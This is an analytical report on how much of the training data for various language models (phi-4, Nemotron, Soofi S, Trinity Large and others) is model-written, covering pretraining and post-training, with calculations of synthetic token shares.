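# The Share of Synthetic Data in Language Model Training

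## What counts as a synthetic token and how the share is calculated

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) defines synthetic data as the output of existing models or automated pipelines. Training data is usually measured in tokens, the units of text a model reads, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. A synthetic token is one that a language model wrote, either from scratch or by rewriting human-written text. The rest of the training data is human-written text, which developers also call organic, natural or real data.

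Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example answers, comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning. Developers often train on the same text more than once. One full pass over a dataset is an epoch, so three epochs over 100 billion unique tokens make 300 billion trained tokens.

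People ask about the synthetic share mostly because they worry about the supply of human text. Kang and colleagues tie the interest in synthetic data to the finite amount of good human text. *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) describes a "data wall", past which information-dense text becomes very scarce. If model-written text can replace human text, the data stock (the estimated total of human-written text usable for training) limits future models less than it otherwise would.

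A high share is weak evidence of a shortage of human text, though, because developers also use synthetic text when they think it teaches better. Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, reject the idea that it is a cheap substitute. They give the example of a human-written maths solution that opens with the final answer. The writer got there by editing back and forth, but a model in training has to predict that answer before seeing any of the reasoning. A model-written solution avoids this problem because the model produced each token from the ones before it. Abdin and colleagues also want facts from web forums to appear in the style of a chat, because the finished model will need them in chats.

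### Kinds of model-made text

Synthetic text varies in how closely it follows a human source, and machine translation follows it most closely. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web documents, roughly 100 billion tokens, into 36 other languages. This produced about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 7.1 trillion counting each translation system's output separately. These tokens are synthetic because a model wrote them, but their content is still that of the 100 billion English tokens. Not all developers label translations as synthetic. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) mention machine-translated German alongside synthetic German when describing the pretraining of the model Soofi S in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

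Rephrasing keeps the language and changes the style or format. Kang and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in clear, well-structured English, roughly like Wikipedia's. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve rewriting prompts, including prompts for a summary, a tutorial, a list of frequently asked questions and a table. Another is for a continuation of the document in the same style, which is only loosely rephrasing because a continuation can contain things the original author never wrote.

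Question-and-answer pairs drawn from a document are a step further from the original text. For phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024, Abdin and colleagues searched books, scientific papers and code for chains of deduction and had a model turn the steps into questions with answers. The pairs keep the source's reasoning but present it in a new form, and the source need not contain any questions.

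In the most fully synthetic case, a model writes from a topic or a seed. Kang and colleagues sampled keywords from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and prompted a 7-billion-parameter model to write textbook chapters about them. The facts in these chapters come from the generator's own training. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, calls this approach "generator-driven" and contrasts it with "source rephrasing". Its team argues that generator-driven text is expensive to produce at scale and inherits the generator's gaps and errors. In 2025, the team judged that rephrasing had become the dominant method.

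Some methods fall between these. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrieved related passages from a pretraining corpus, grouped them by topic, planned a table of contents for each group and assembled textbooks from sections grounded in the sources. The method produced 686,000 books totaling 32 billion tokens. Each section is based on human text, although the book as a whole has no single source document.

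Synthetic methods differ in how much they depend on the supply of human text. Translation and rephrasing need a human source for every document they produce, so they can extend the stock of human text but not replace it. Generation from a keyword needs almost no human text as input, although the generator was trained on a great deal of it.

### Text that a model selected, and AI text that nobody labelled

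Developers also use models to select training text rather than write it. Niklaus and colleagues took their web pages from a collection in which a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings scores each page from 0 to 5 for educational quality. Abdin and colleagues filtered web archives with small classifiers they had trained on about a million labels from language models. People wrote the pages that pass such a filter, so the tokens count as human-written, even if a model influenced the selection.

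Unlabelled AI text is harder to count because web crawlers collect AI-written pages along with all the others. A developer who reports a quantity of "web data" may therefore be counting some synthetic tokens as human. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in a July 2026 sample. Pew Research Center, which published the analysis that August, drew 10,000 random pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots going back to January 2021. It ran their text through Open Pangram, a detection model that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages in snapshots from before ChatGPT's release, presumably by mistake.

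New pages differ greatly from the web as a whole. Among pages in the July 2026 sample dated after ChatGPT's release, Pew's figure is 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and those are not a random subset. But *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which used a different archive and a related detector, also found roughly 35% for English-language websites newly published by mid-2025.

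A later estimate for the whole web is much higher. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They too used Open Pangram, but they added a second detector for English pages and corrected statistically for false alarms and misses. They note that Pew's figure is the raw rate of flagged pages, so it includes the detector's errors.

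That criticism is fair, but it probably explains only part of the gap. In their tests, Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text. Adjusting Pew's 10% for that rate and for 1% false alarms raises it only to about 13%. Pew also used a stricter detector setting. Visokay and colleagues' setting wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so Pew's presumably misses more AI text than the 72% figure implies. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about two-fifths of the crawled pages. The evidence can only place the AI-generated share of English pages roughly between a tenth and a third.

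Both estimates count pages rather than tokens, and pages differ in length. Developers also filter a crawl heavily before training on it. The filtering may remove much of the AI text, since Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A corpus that pools snapshots from many years will contain a smaller share of AI text than the latest snapshot does. Still, any synthetic share calculated from a developer's own labels omits this text and is in that respect too low by an unknown amount.

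### The formula

The share that matters for what a model actually learned from is a share of trained tokens:

$$\text{synthetic share} = \frac{\sum_{s} U_s \times E_s}{T}$$

The sum runs over the synthetic sources. $U_s$ is the number of unique tokens in source $s$, $E_s$ is the number of epochs the model trains on that source, and $T$ is the total number of trained tokens from all sources, including human-written ones.

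Droste and colleagues published a source-by-source count of this kind for Soofi S. One largely synthetic collection of science and reasoning text was repeated for five epochs, which brought it to 1,353.5 billion tokens, or 5.9% of the mixture for the first phase of training. The full pool for that phase held about 23 trillion tokens after repetition, but the run consumed only about 20 trillion. Because all categories were shuffled evenly, the percentages should still hold for the tokens consumed, but the absolute counts do not. Most of the counts also come from the public descriptions of the datasets, whose makers used different tokenizers, so a share calculated from them is accurate to about one percentage point at best.

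Several other percentages are also called the synthetic share. The share of unique tokens ignores epochs, so it understates any source that the developer repeated often. The share of a released dataset may differ a lot from the share of what a given model was trained on. For example, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) built NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset partly by rephrasing web pages. Droste and colleagues used it for Soofi S, but they repeated its high-quality and synthetic parts and left out its medium-quality parts. The share of examples, common in post-training, ignores length. If half the examples in a set are synthetic and those are ten times as long as the others, the synthetic share is 50% by examples and 91% by tokens.

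### A worked example: phi-4

Abdin and colleagues pretrained phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens and published the unique token count and number of epochs for each part of the mixture, so the formula applies directly. The last column is the product of these two numbers.

| Source | Share of trained tokens | Unique tokens | Epochs | Trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 15% | 1.3T | 1.2 | 1.56T |
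| Web rewrites | 15% | 290B | 5.2 | 1.51T |
| Synthetic | 40% | 290B | 13.8 | 4.00T |
| Code (human and synthetic mixed) | 20% | 820B | 2.4 | 1.97T |
| Acquired sources (academic data, books and the like) | 10% | 580B | 1.7 | 0.99T |

The products add up to 10.02 trillion, so the published figures are consistent with one another. The synthetic share calculated from them depends on which rows go into the numerator.

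| Rows counted as synthetic | Share of trained tokens | Share of unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "Synthetic" only | 40% | 9% |
| "Synthetic" and web rewrites | 55% | 18% |
| "Synthetic", web rewrites and all code | 75% | 43% |

The 40% figure counts only the data labelled synthetic in the mixture table. The 55% figure adds web rewrites and is the better answer, because a model wrote them and Abdin and colleagues describe them as a sub-category of synthetic data. The 75% figure, which also counts all the code, is a ceiling, because some of the code certainly came from people. An extra stage of 250 billion tokens, which taught the model to handle longer documents, could change these figures by only a point or two. Unlabelled AI text also matters little here, since it would add only 1.5 points if models had written a tenth of the filtered web pages.

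The synthetic share of unique tokens is far lower, about 18% with rewrites included, because Abdin and colleagues trained on the "synthetic" row almost fourteen times and the web row little more than once. They based this choice on smaller ablation experiments. The supply of human text for this 10-trillion-token run consisted of 1.9 trillion unique tokens of web and acquired text, some of the 820 billion tokens of code, and whatever human text was used to make the synthetic data.

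Abdin and colleagues also write that their synthetic datasets total about 400 billion "unweighted" tokens, but the table lists 290 billion without the rewrites and 580 billion with them. The 400 billion may include some 110 billion tokens of synthetic code, which the table counts under code. If so, and if the model trained on that code for the same 2.4 epochs as the rest of the code row, the full synthetic share would be about 58%. This is a guess, and Abdin and colleagues do not reconcile the numbers.

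The text in the "synthetic" row was generated from existing material. The team made about fifty types of dataset, each with its own seeds and chain of prompts. The seeds were mostly human-written passages from web pages, books and code repositories that had scored well for reasoning and educational value, along with questions collected from websites and forums. To pick questions of useful difficulty, the team had a model answer each one several times, then discarded those on which all the answers agreed (too easy) and those on which none did (too hard or too vague). A series of prompts then turned the passages into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning. In a further step called self-revision, a model criticised and improved its own draft.

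For code, the team also used "instruction reversal", in which a model reads existing code and writes an instruction that could have led to it. The instruction comes before the code in the training document. The team kept only the pairs in which code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original. They checked synthetic code by running it against tests.

Some of the resulting documents are part human and part synthetic. For example, an instruction-reversal pair can combine a model-written instruction with human-written code. The team also gathered tens of millions of human-written problems and solutions, found that many of the questions lacked an accurate solution, and replaced those solutions with model-written answers. To make the answers more accurate, it used majority votes among several attempts. The five rows of the mixture table don't separate the human and synthetic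 parts of such documents.

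## Synthetic shares disclosed for pretraining, 2023 to 2026

Few developers publish a mixture table as detailed as phi-4's. Most describe how they made their synthetic data, and some say how much they made, but readers usually have to calculate its share of the tokens the model was trained on, if the published information allows it. In this section's table, "stated" means the developer gave the share, "derived" means it follows from published counts or percentages, and "undisclosed" means the developer published too little to calculate it.

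| Model | Date | Parameters | Trained tokens | Synthetic share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3B | 0.15T | 80%, or about 83% with older data | Stated, then derived |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | None given | Undisclosed |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | up to 72B | 18T | None given | Undisclosed |
| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14B | 10T | 55% | Derived |
| Nemotron-H | 2025 | up to 56B | up to 20T | No overall figure | Undisclosed |
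| Qwen3 | April 2025 | up to 235B | 36T | None given ("trillions" of tokens) | Undisclosed |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 32B | 25T | About 47% | Derived |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 400B | 17T | About 40% on an untested assumption | Undisclosed |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 120B | 25T | No overall figure | Undisclosed |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | 550B | 20T | No overall figure | Undisclosed |
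| Soofi S | July 2026 | 32B | 26.7T | 34% to 54% | Derived |
| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None given | Undisclosed |

### From phi-1.5 to Qwen3

The oldest and smallest model, phi-1.5, has the highest synthetic share. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reports training it on 150 billion tokens, with 80% drawn from about 20 billion tokens of newly generated, textbook-like text and 20% from the training data of an earlier model, phi-1. The often-quoted figure of 80% counts only the new data and is slightly too low for all synthetic data, because the phi-1 dataset contained 1 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks and exercises alongside about 6 billion tokens of filtered human-written code. If the run sampled that dataset evenly, about another 3% of the training tokens were synthetic.

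Second-hand accounts can misstate how much of a model's training data was synthetic. In the Berkeley lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026) describes phi-1 as trained on roughly 7 billion synthetic textbook tokens, but most of those tokens were human-written code.

The developers of much larger models disclosed less. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) breaks the pretraining mixture down by subject: roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. This breakdown doesn't show how much of the data was synthetic, because mathematics text, for example, can be written by a person or generated by a model.

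The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that Alibaba's Qwen team used its earlier models to generate data for mathematics, code and general knowledge, but gives no quantity. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that models generated "trillions" of tokens in the form of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Two trillion tokens used once would be about 6% of Qwen3's 36 trillion pretraining tokens. The real share could be several times higher, since "trillions" could mean far more than two trillion and the report does not say how often the team repeated the data.

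### Nemotron-CC and the models trained on it

NVIDIA has published far more about its data. Several rows of the table involve its Nemotron-CC dataset, because NVIDIA and the Soofi team both trained on it or its successors. *Nemotron-H* (2025) summarises the method, which varies with the quality of the source page. Three classifiers together sorted English pages from Common Crawl into five quality levels. Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, then rewrote the lowest-quality pages once, in the style of Wikipedia, to remove noise and errors. It rewrote the highest-quality pages in five ways: as Wikipedia-style text, varied questions and answers, condensed passages, extracted knowledge and lists of facts. NVIDIA did not rephrase pages in the three levels in between.

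Because of this design, most of the synthetic text comes from a small part of the web. The model turned 451 billion tokens of high-quality text into 1,537 billion synthetic tokens, about 3.4 for every original token. It turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality text into 336 billion.

The finished dataset holds about 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion, or 30%, are synthetic. The synthetic share of a model's training data may differ. For example, a mixture of only the high-quality pages and their rewrites would be 73% synthetic.

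When NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-H models, it changed the original proportions of Nemotron-CC by giving higher-quality sources more weight, and it varied the training mixture over four phases. It also added synthetic text from outside the dataset. Model-written dialogues expanded a mathematics collection from 14 billion to more than 100 billion tokens, and another 230 billion tokens were "SFT-style" data, meaning prompts and answers in the format of supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA gives a breakdown by category for each phase, but no overall synthetic share.

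For the next generation, NVIDIA extended rephrasing to medium-high-quality pages, which it had not rephrased before. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), applying five prompts to these pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots produced 2.1 trillion new tokens, more than all the synthetic text in the original Nemotron-CC. NVIDIA also translated web pages from nine languages into English and rephrased the best translations.

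Droste and colleagues list Nemotron 3 Nano's training mixture by category, next to that of Soofi S. In the first phase, synthetic web text made up 32.1% of the mixture and SFT-style data 14.6%, for a synthetic share of about 47%. In the second phase, the share rose to 55% because SFT-style and reasoning data doubled to 29.4% while synthetic web text fell to 25.4%. The second phase covered only 1.5 trillion of the 25 trillion tokens, so the overall share is still about 47%.

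This is probably an underestimate, because NVIDIA counts synthetic code under code, which made up 15.3% of the first phase, and doesn't separate it from human-written code. In the first phase of Soofi S, which used several of the same code datasets, about 35% of the code was synthetic. The same proportion in Nano would add about five percentage points to the synthetic share.

The synthetic shares of the two larger models are harder to determine. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA says it used Nano's mixture but added a collection of text from PDFs and moved to the second phase after 80% of training instead of 94%. If Nano's percentages otherwise stayed the same, Super's synthetic share would be about 48%.

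*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that web crawl data made up about 49% of the 15-trillion-token first phase and 38% of the 5-trillion-token second phase for NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model. These percentages combine human-written pages with model-written versions and exclude the SFT-style data and other synthetic sets, so the synthetic share could be higher or lower.

Crawl data made up 51% of Nano's first phase and 36% of its second, close to Ultra's figures, and about two-thirds of it was synthetic. If Ultra's crawl data had the same ratio, rewritten web text would make up very roughly 30% of its training data, not counting any SFT-style data. NVIDIA also added synthetic legal questions, fact questions and multiple-choice exercises for Ultra, but does not disclose their share of the mixture.

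### Trinity Large

The amount of synthetic text reported for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the American company Arcee, is easily mistaken for a share of its training data. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) write in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, 1 trillion multilingual text and 0.8 trillion code. The mixture for Trinity Large contained 20 trillion tokens, of which the model trained on 17 trillion.

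The synthetic share is 40%, or 8 trillion of the mixture's 20 trillion tokens. Dividing the 8 trillion by the 17 trillion tokens the team sampled wrongly gives 47%. The team sampled in proportion from all three phases of the mixture, so the sample would have left out some of the synthetic text too.

Even the 40% figure holds only if all 8 trillion tokens entered the mixture exactly once, which Sirovatka and colleagues do not say. Filtering after generation would lower the share, and repeating the best synthetic documents would raise it. Some of the 8 trillion may also have gone only into the separate 10-trillion-token mixture for the two smaller Trinity models. About 40% is plausible for a company whose data supplier specialises in rephrasing, but it is a guess about the mixture, not a disclosed figure.

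### Soofi S

Soofi S, which a German consortium trained between March and May 2026, requires no such assumption because Droste and colleagues published a source-by-source count. Training used about 20 trillion tokens in the first phase, 6.6 trillion in an annealing phase of higher-quality data, and 0.1 trillion in a final phase of long documents. It is still unclear which sources count as synthetic.

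The narrowest count includes only question-and-answer rewrites of web pages and the sources labeled synthetic in the tables. These make up 8.2 trillion of the 23.1 trillion tokens in the first-phase pool. About 6.9 trillion come from rewritten web pages and 1.2 trillion from code data, such as model-written code reviews and translations between programming languages.

A wider count adds the SFT-style sets, the reasoning sets, a collection of specialised science text and some rewritten code. Models wrote most of this material, but some prompts and problems came from people, and the tables do not separate these from the model-written text. The widest count also includes machine translation.

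| Sources counted as synthetic | First phase | Annealing | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled synthetic, and question-and-answer rewrites | 35% | 32% | 34% |
| The same, plus mixed sources | 49% | 55% | 51% |
| The same, plus machine translation | 51% | 64% | 54% |

The synthetic share falls slightly during annealing under the narrowest definition but rises by 13 points under the widest. The rise is largely due to the team adding 571 billion tokens of German text translated from ClimbMix, an English web collection. Since translations count as synthetic, and model-written answers probably dominate the mixed sources, the true share is likely nearer 54% than 34%.

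Even the 54% figure depends on whether text cleaned by a model counts as synthetic. For web pages containing code, NVIDIA used phi-4 to strip out menus and other clutter while keeping the code and formulas, and it used a similar method for mathematics pages. The table above counts both collections as human-written because the model was supposed to preserve their content. Under a stricter definition that treats any model output as synthetic, they would add about eight percentage points. The table also counts ClimbMix as a single human-written source, including any synthetic text inside it.

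### What closed developers disclose

The synthetic share cannot be calculated for the leading closed models, because their developers publish no comparable figures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) lists public internet data, data from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", but does not mention synthetic pretraining data as a separate source. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) lists data that the company generated internally. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) lists AI-generated synthetic data. None of the three cards gives a token count, a data mixture or a synthetic share, or separates synthetic data for pretraining from synthetic data for post-training.

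European rules may not fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers state in the template whether they used AI-generated data made by or for them, what kinds of data these were (such as text or images), and which models generated them. They do not have to state how much synthetic data they used, and they report the total amount of text only in broad bands, the highest of which covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. A provider could therefore complete the template without revealing whether its synthetic share was 5% or 50%.

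### Whether the share has risen

The absolute volume of synthetic data has risen. The largest open attempt to reproduce phi-style data in early 2024, Cosmopedia, reached 25 billion tokens, according to Tramel. Within about a year, Nemotron-CC had 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, and DatologyAI had generated more than 8 trillion by February 2026. Models are also trained on more synthetic tokens, counting repeats. Phi-1.5 was trained on about 0.12 trillion, phi-4 on about 5.5 trillion, Nemotron 3 Nano on about 12 trillion, and Soofi S on between 9 and 14 trillion.

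Falling costs help explain this growth. Tramel estimates that generating 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 15% as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens. He also expects the cost of each generated token to fall about tenfold with each new generation of graphics chips. Tramel is a researcher at the company that sells the chips, but there is little doubt that costs are falling.

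The evidence on the share is more mixed, because few of the figures are comparable. Between Microsoft's phi-1.5 and phi-4, the share fell from about 83% to 55%, while the volume of synthetic data grew more than fortyfold. This comparison is also imperfect, because phi-1.5 was a small experiment in training almost entirely on textbook-like data and phi-4 was meant for general use.

Nemotron 3 Nano and Soofi S are the most closely matched models, with the same architecture and similar token budgets, and Droste and colleagues sort both mixtures into the same categories. Synthetic web text, SFT-style data and reasoning data make up about 47% of Nano's mixture and 44% of Soofi S's. (The 44% is lower than the 54% above because these categories leave out synthetic code and German translations.) The small drop reflects a choice to make room for more German, so it is not evidence that developers in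 general are using less synthetic data. The comparison between Nano and Ultra does not suggest a rise either, since crawl data takes up nearly the same share of both mixtures.

Over a longer period, the share in large open models has probably risen a great deal. Cosmopedia's 25 billion tokens would have been less than 0.2% of Llama 3's training data if used once. In early 2024, a developer who wanted a large synthetic share in a run of that size would have had to generate trillions of tokens privately. By the end of 2025, synthetic data normally made up a third to a half of the total at NVIDIA, and any developer could download most of the data. The comparable figures show no further increase from then until mid-2026.

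This conclusion rests on only four models whose synthetic share can be calculated. Two of them were trained on much of the same data, so they are not independent. The sample may also overrepresent high shares, because companies that invest heavily in synthetic data have a reason to write about it. Tramel ends his lecture by calling synthetic pretraining the way frontier models are built. That may be true, but his slides give no synthetic share for any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

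## Synthetic shares in post-training data

Models write a larger share of post-training data than of pretraining data. The best-known figure is for Nemotron-4 340B, which NVIDIA released in June 2024. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that over 98% of the data used to align the model was synthetic. Alignment here covers supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers and preference fine-tuning on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer is better than the other.

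### The 98% figure for Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA first generated prompts using Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral. Mixtral listed broad topics and then subtopics, for a total of about 3,000 including some that people collected by hand. It wrote questions and writing tasks about these topics, then made each one more specific because the first versions were usually very short. For mathematics prompts it used about 17,000 keywords, and for programming about 12,000. NVIDIA also gave it web documents and had it write instructions to go with them, such as a request for a summary.

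Models also wrote the answers. For the SFT dialogues, a model played both the user and the assistant over three turns. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, then rated each dialogue, and NVIDIA discarded those that scored below a threshold.

For the preference data, several intermediate versions of Nemotron answered each prompt. If a task had a known solution or a program could check the answer, NVIDIA paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. For other tasks, it first used a language model to judge the answers and later used the reward model. On a test of difficult chat comparisons, the reward model picked the better answer 87% of the time and the language model only 54%, little better than chance.

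People annotated only about 20,000 examples. NVIDIA used 10,000 of them for SFT and the other 10,000, a dataset called HelpSteer2, for reward model training and preference fine-tuning.

NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the 98% refers to examples or tokens, but the sizes of its datasets are consistent with a count of examples. It used about 800,000 code examples and 200,000 general examples for supervised fine-tuning, then 160,000 examples for one method of preference fine-tuning and 300,000 for another.

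| Examples counted | Total | Human-annotated | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets | 1,460,000 | 20,000 | 98.6% |
| SFT only | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| Preference fine-tuning only | 460,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% |
| All except the code set | 660,000 | 20,000 | 97.0% |

The two preference sets may overlap, but counting only the larger one still gives an overall synthetic share of 98.5%. The share of tokens could be different, but NVIDIA doesn't give the token counts needed to calculate it.

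The 98% also depends on what NVIDIA counted as human data. It added parts of several older public datasets, including science problems, questions about financial reports and human-annotated questions about documents. These seem to be separate from the 20,000 examples, and NVIDIA doesn't give their size. If they include another 9,000 or so human-written examples, the synthetic share is below 98%.

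Even if the figure is right, it leaves out much of the human contribution. Some prompts came from real users, through the public chat collections LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT. The LMSYS prompts were harder on average than the synthetic ones, judging by the lower scores Mixtral's answers received. During SFT, NVIDIA trained the model only on the assistant's side of each dialogue, so human-written prompts wouldn't count towards a share of trained tokens. The human labels in HelpSteer2 covered under 1% of the examples, but the reward model trained on them filtered the synthetic dialogues and ranked most of the preference data.

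The figure also excludes pretraining. NVIDIA describes the 9 trillion pretraining tokens as 70% English text, 15% text in other languages and 15% code, and lists no synthetic share.

### Llama 3, Qwen and phi-4

Meta relied more on human judgement for Llama 3, which it post-trained in six rounds. In each round, annotators talked to the models, compared two answers at each turn and sometimes edited the better one. For SFT, Meta took the annotators' prompts, typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each from its latest model, and kept the answer that its reward model scored highest. It also added small amounts of human-curated data, along with synthetic data for particular skills, including over 2.7 million code examples.

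*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that most of Llama 3's post-training data is model-generated, but gives no overall percentage. Thomas Scialom, who led the post-training, told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that the data contained basically no human-written answers. That is a slight exaggeration, because it included human-edited answers and human-curated data.

Meta gives percentages by source for its multilingual SFT data, which made up about 3% of the examples in its main SFT mix. Human annotations were 2.4%, model-written answers 18.8%, and translated reasoning problems 34.6%. The remaining 44.2% came from other language datasets, such as exam questions and existing translations, which Meta reformatted as dialogues. The synthetic share is therefore between 53% and 98%, depending on how much of the reformatted data is counted as synthetic.

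The Qwen team also combined human and synthetic data. According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), human annotation supplied target answers and preference pairs, and automated methods then produced a "substantial volume" of further data. For Qwen2.5, the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports over a million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. These figures do not separate human-written data from synthetic data.

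Microsoft fine-tuned phi-4 on about 8 billion tokens of SFT data, then ran two rounds of preference fine-tuning. The first used about 250,000 pairs, mostly contrasting single tokens that had a large effect on whether the model would reach a correct answer. The second used about 850,000 pairs of full answers written by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 itself. GPT-4o judged these answers, so the preference labels were synthetic too.

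Synthetic data took over for several reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, dates the change to GPT-4-class models, because earlier ones such as Llama 2 were too unreliable to generate or check training data. The developers of Ling, a 300-billion-parameter model, started with one to two million human-annotated and open-source examples. Their paper *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) attributes the growing role of synthetic data to a shrinking supply of human data and the cost of annotation.

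*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets. Models trained on synthetic data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. On helpfulness, human data matched synthetic data only at budgets about 100 times larger, and on summarisation it fell short at every budget tested. Low cost alone could therefore explain a high synthetic share in post-training.

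### Why post-training barely changes the total

Phi-4's 8 billion SFT tokens equal 0.08% of its 10 trillion pretraining tokens. If all of them were synthetic, the synthetic share of its training data as a whole would rise from 55% to about 55.04%. The 850,000 preference pairs would add little, since even at 2,000 tokens per pair they would total only 1.7 billion tokens.

The proportion is larger for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA released in June 2026, but still tiny. The main SFT run used 204,800 sequences of up to 294,912 tokens and 19,200 sequences of up to 515,000 tokens. That is at most 70 billion tokens, or 0.35% of the 20 trillion used in pretraining. The SFT-style data that NVIDIA and the Soofi team included in pretraining affects the total much more.

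### Human-written data in 2026

Other companies' models wrote most of the SFT answers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 3.7 million mathematics examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced 3.5 million competitive programming examples, and GLM-5 wrote the chat answers. People wrote many of the tasks, including programming contest problems, GitHub issues and opening prompts from real chats. NVIDIA also worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer.

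Some of the answers were human-written too. A set of about 1.2 million chip-design examples uses designs from open-source repositories as the correct solutions. Models wrote the specifications, or removed features and inserted bugs for the trained model to repair. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person writes the question and a model writes the answer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* doesn't give totals for the human and synthetic parts across NVIDIA's datasets.

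NVIDIA's next report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes its SFT data as mostly synthetic but gives no percentage. It does give a breakdown for a 65.4-billion-token stage before SFT that taught software engineering. About 65% of those tokens were what NVIDIA calls natural data, meaning GitHub issues with their fixes, whole code repositories, edit histories and build logs. Another 10% were records of AI agents at work, and the remaining 25% repeated data from earlier stages. NVIDIA added this stage partly because very long SFT can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning.

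Even the tasks are now often synthetic. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that the developers mainly used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 both to create SFT tasks and to carry them out. The Manning edition of the textbook also says that model-written answers have largely replaced human ones, but that human data still matters for establishing correct answers and at the limits of what models can do.

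### Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a set of software tests, a known answer or another model. Because the model trains on its own attempts, 100% of the trained tokens are synthetic, even if people wrote every task.

The number of tasks can be very small. For the reasoning stage of Qwen3, the Qwen team used 3,995 problems, each paired with a way to check the answer. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 170 training steps raised the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 70.1 to 85.1. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using about 30,000 tasks, prepared partly by manual annotation, for the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL.

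The volume of model-written text is much larger. Nemotron 3.5 Super had 120 steps of general reinforcement learning, with 8,192 attempts per step and 16 per prompt. That makes about 983,000 attempts at some 61,000 prompts, counting repeats. Each attempt was limited to 128,000 tokens, so the total is below 130 billion, or roughly 0.5% of the 26 trillion tokens NVIDIA had already used for main pretraining and a later distillation run. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't change this model's overall synthetic share much either. The leading closed developers may use far more reinforcement learning.

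On-policy distillation creates the same problem. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised teacher models in areas such as software engineering, search and safety. The main model, called the student, then wrote answers, and the teacher for that area scored every token:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token the student wrote, and $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far. The teacher assigns the token probability $\pi_T$, and the student assigns it $\pi_S$. If $\pi_T$ is higher than $\pi_S$, the score is positive and training makes the token more likely.

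In on-policy distillation, the student trains on text it wrote itself, with feedback from the teacher, whereas in ordinary, off-policy distillation it trains on answers the teacher wrote. The synthetic share is 100% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two methods apart.

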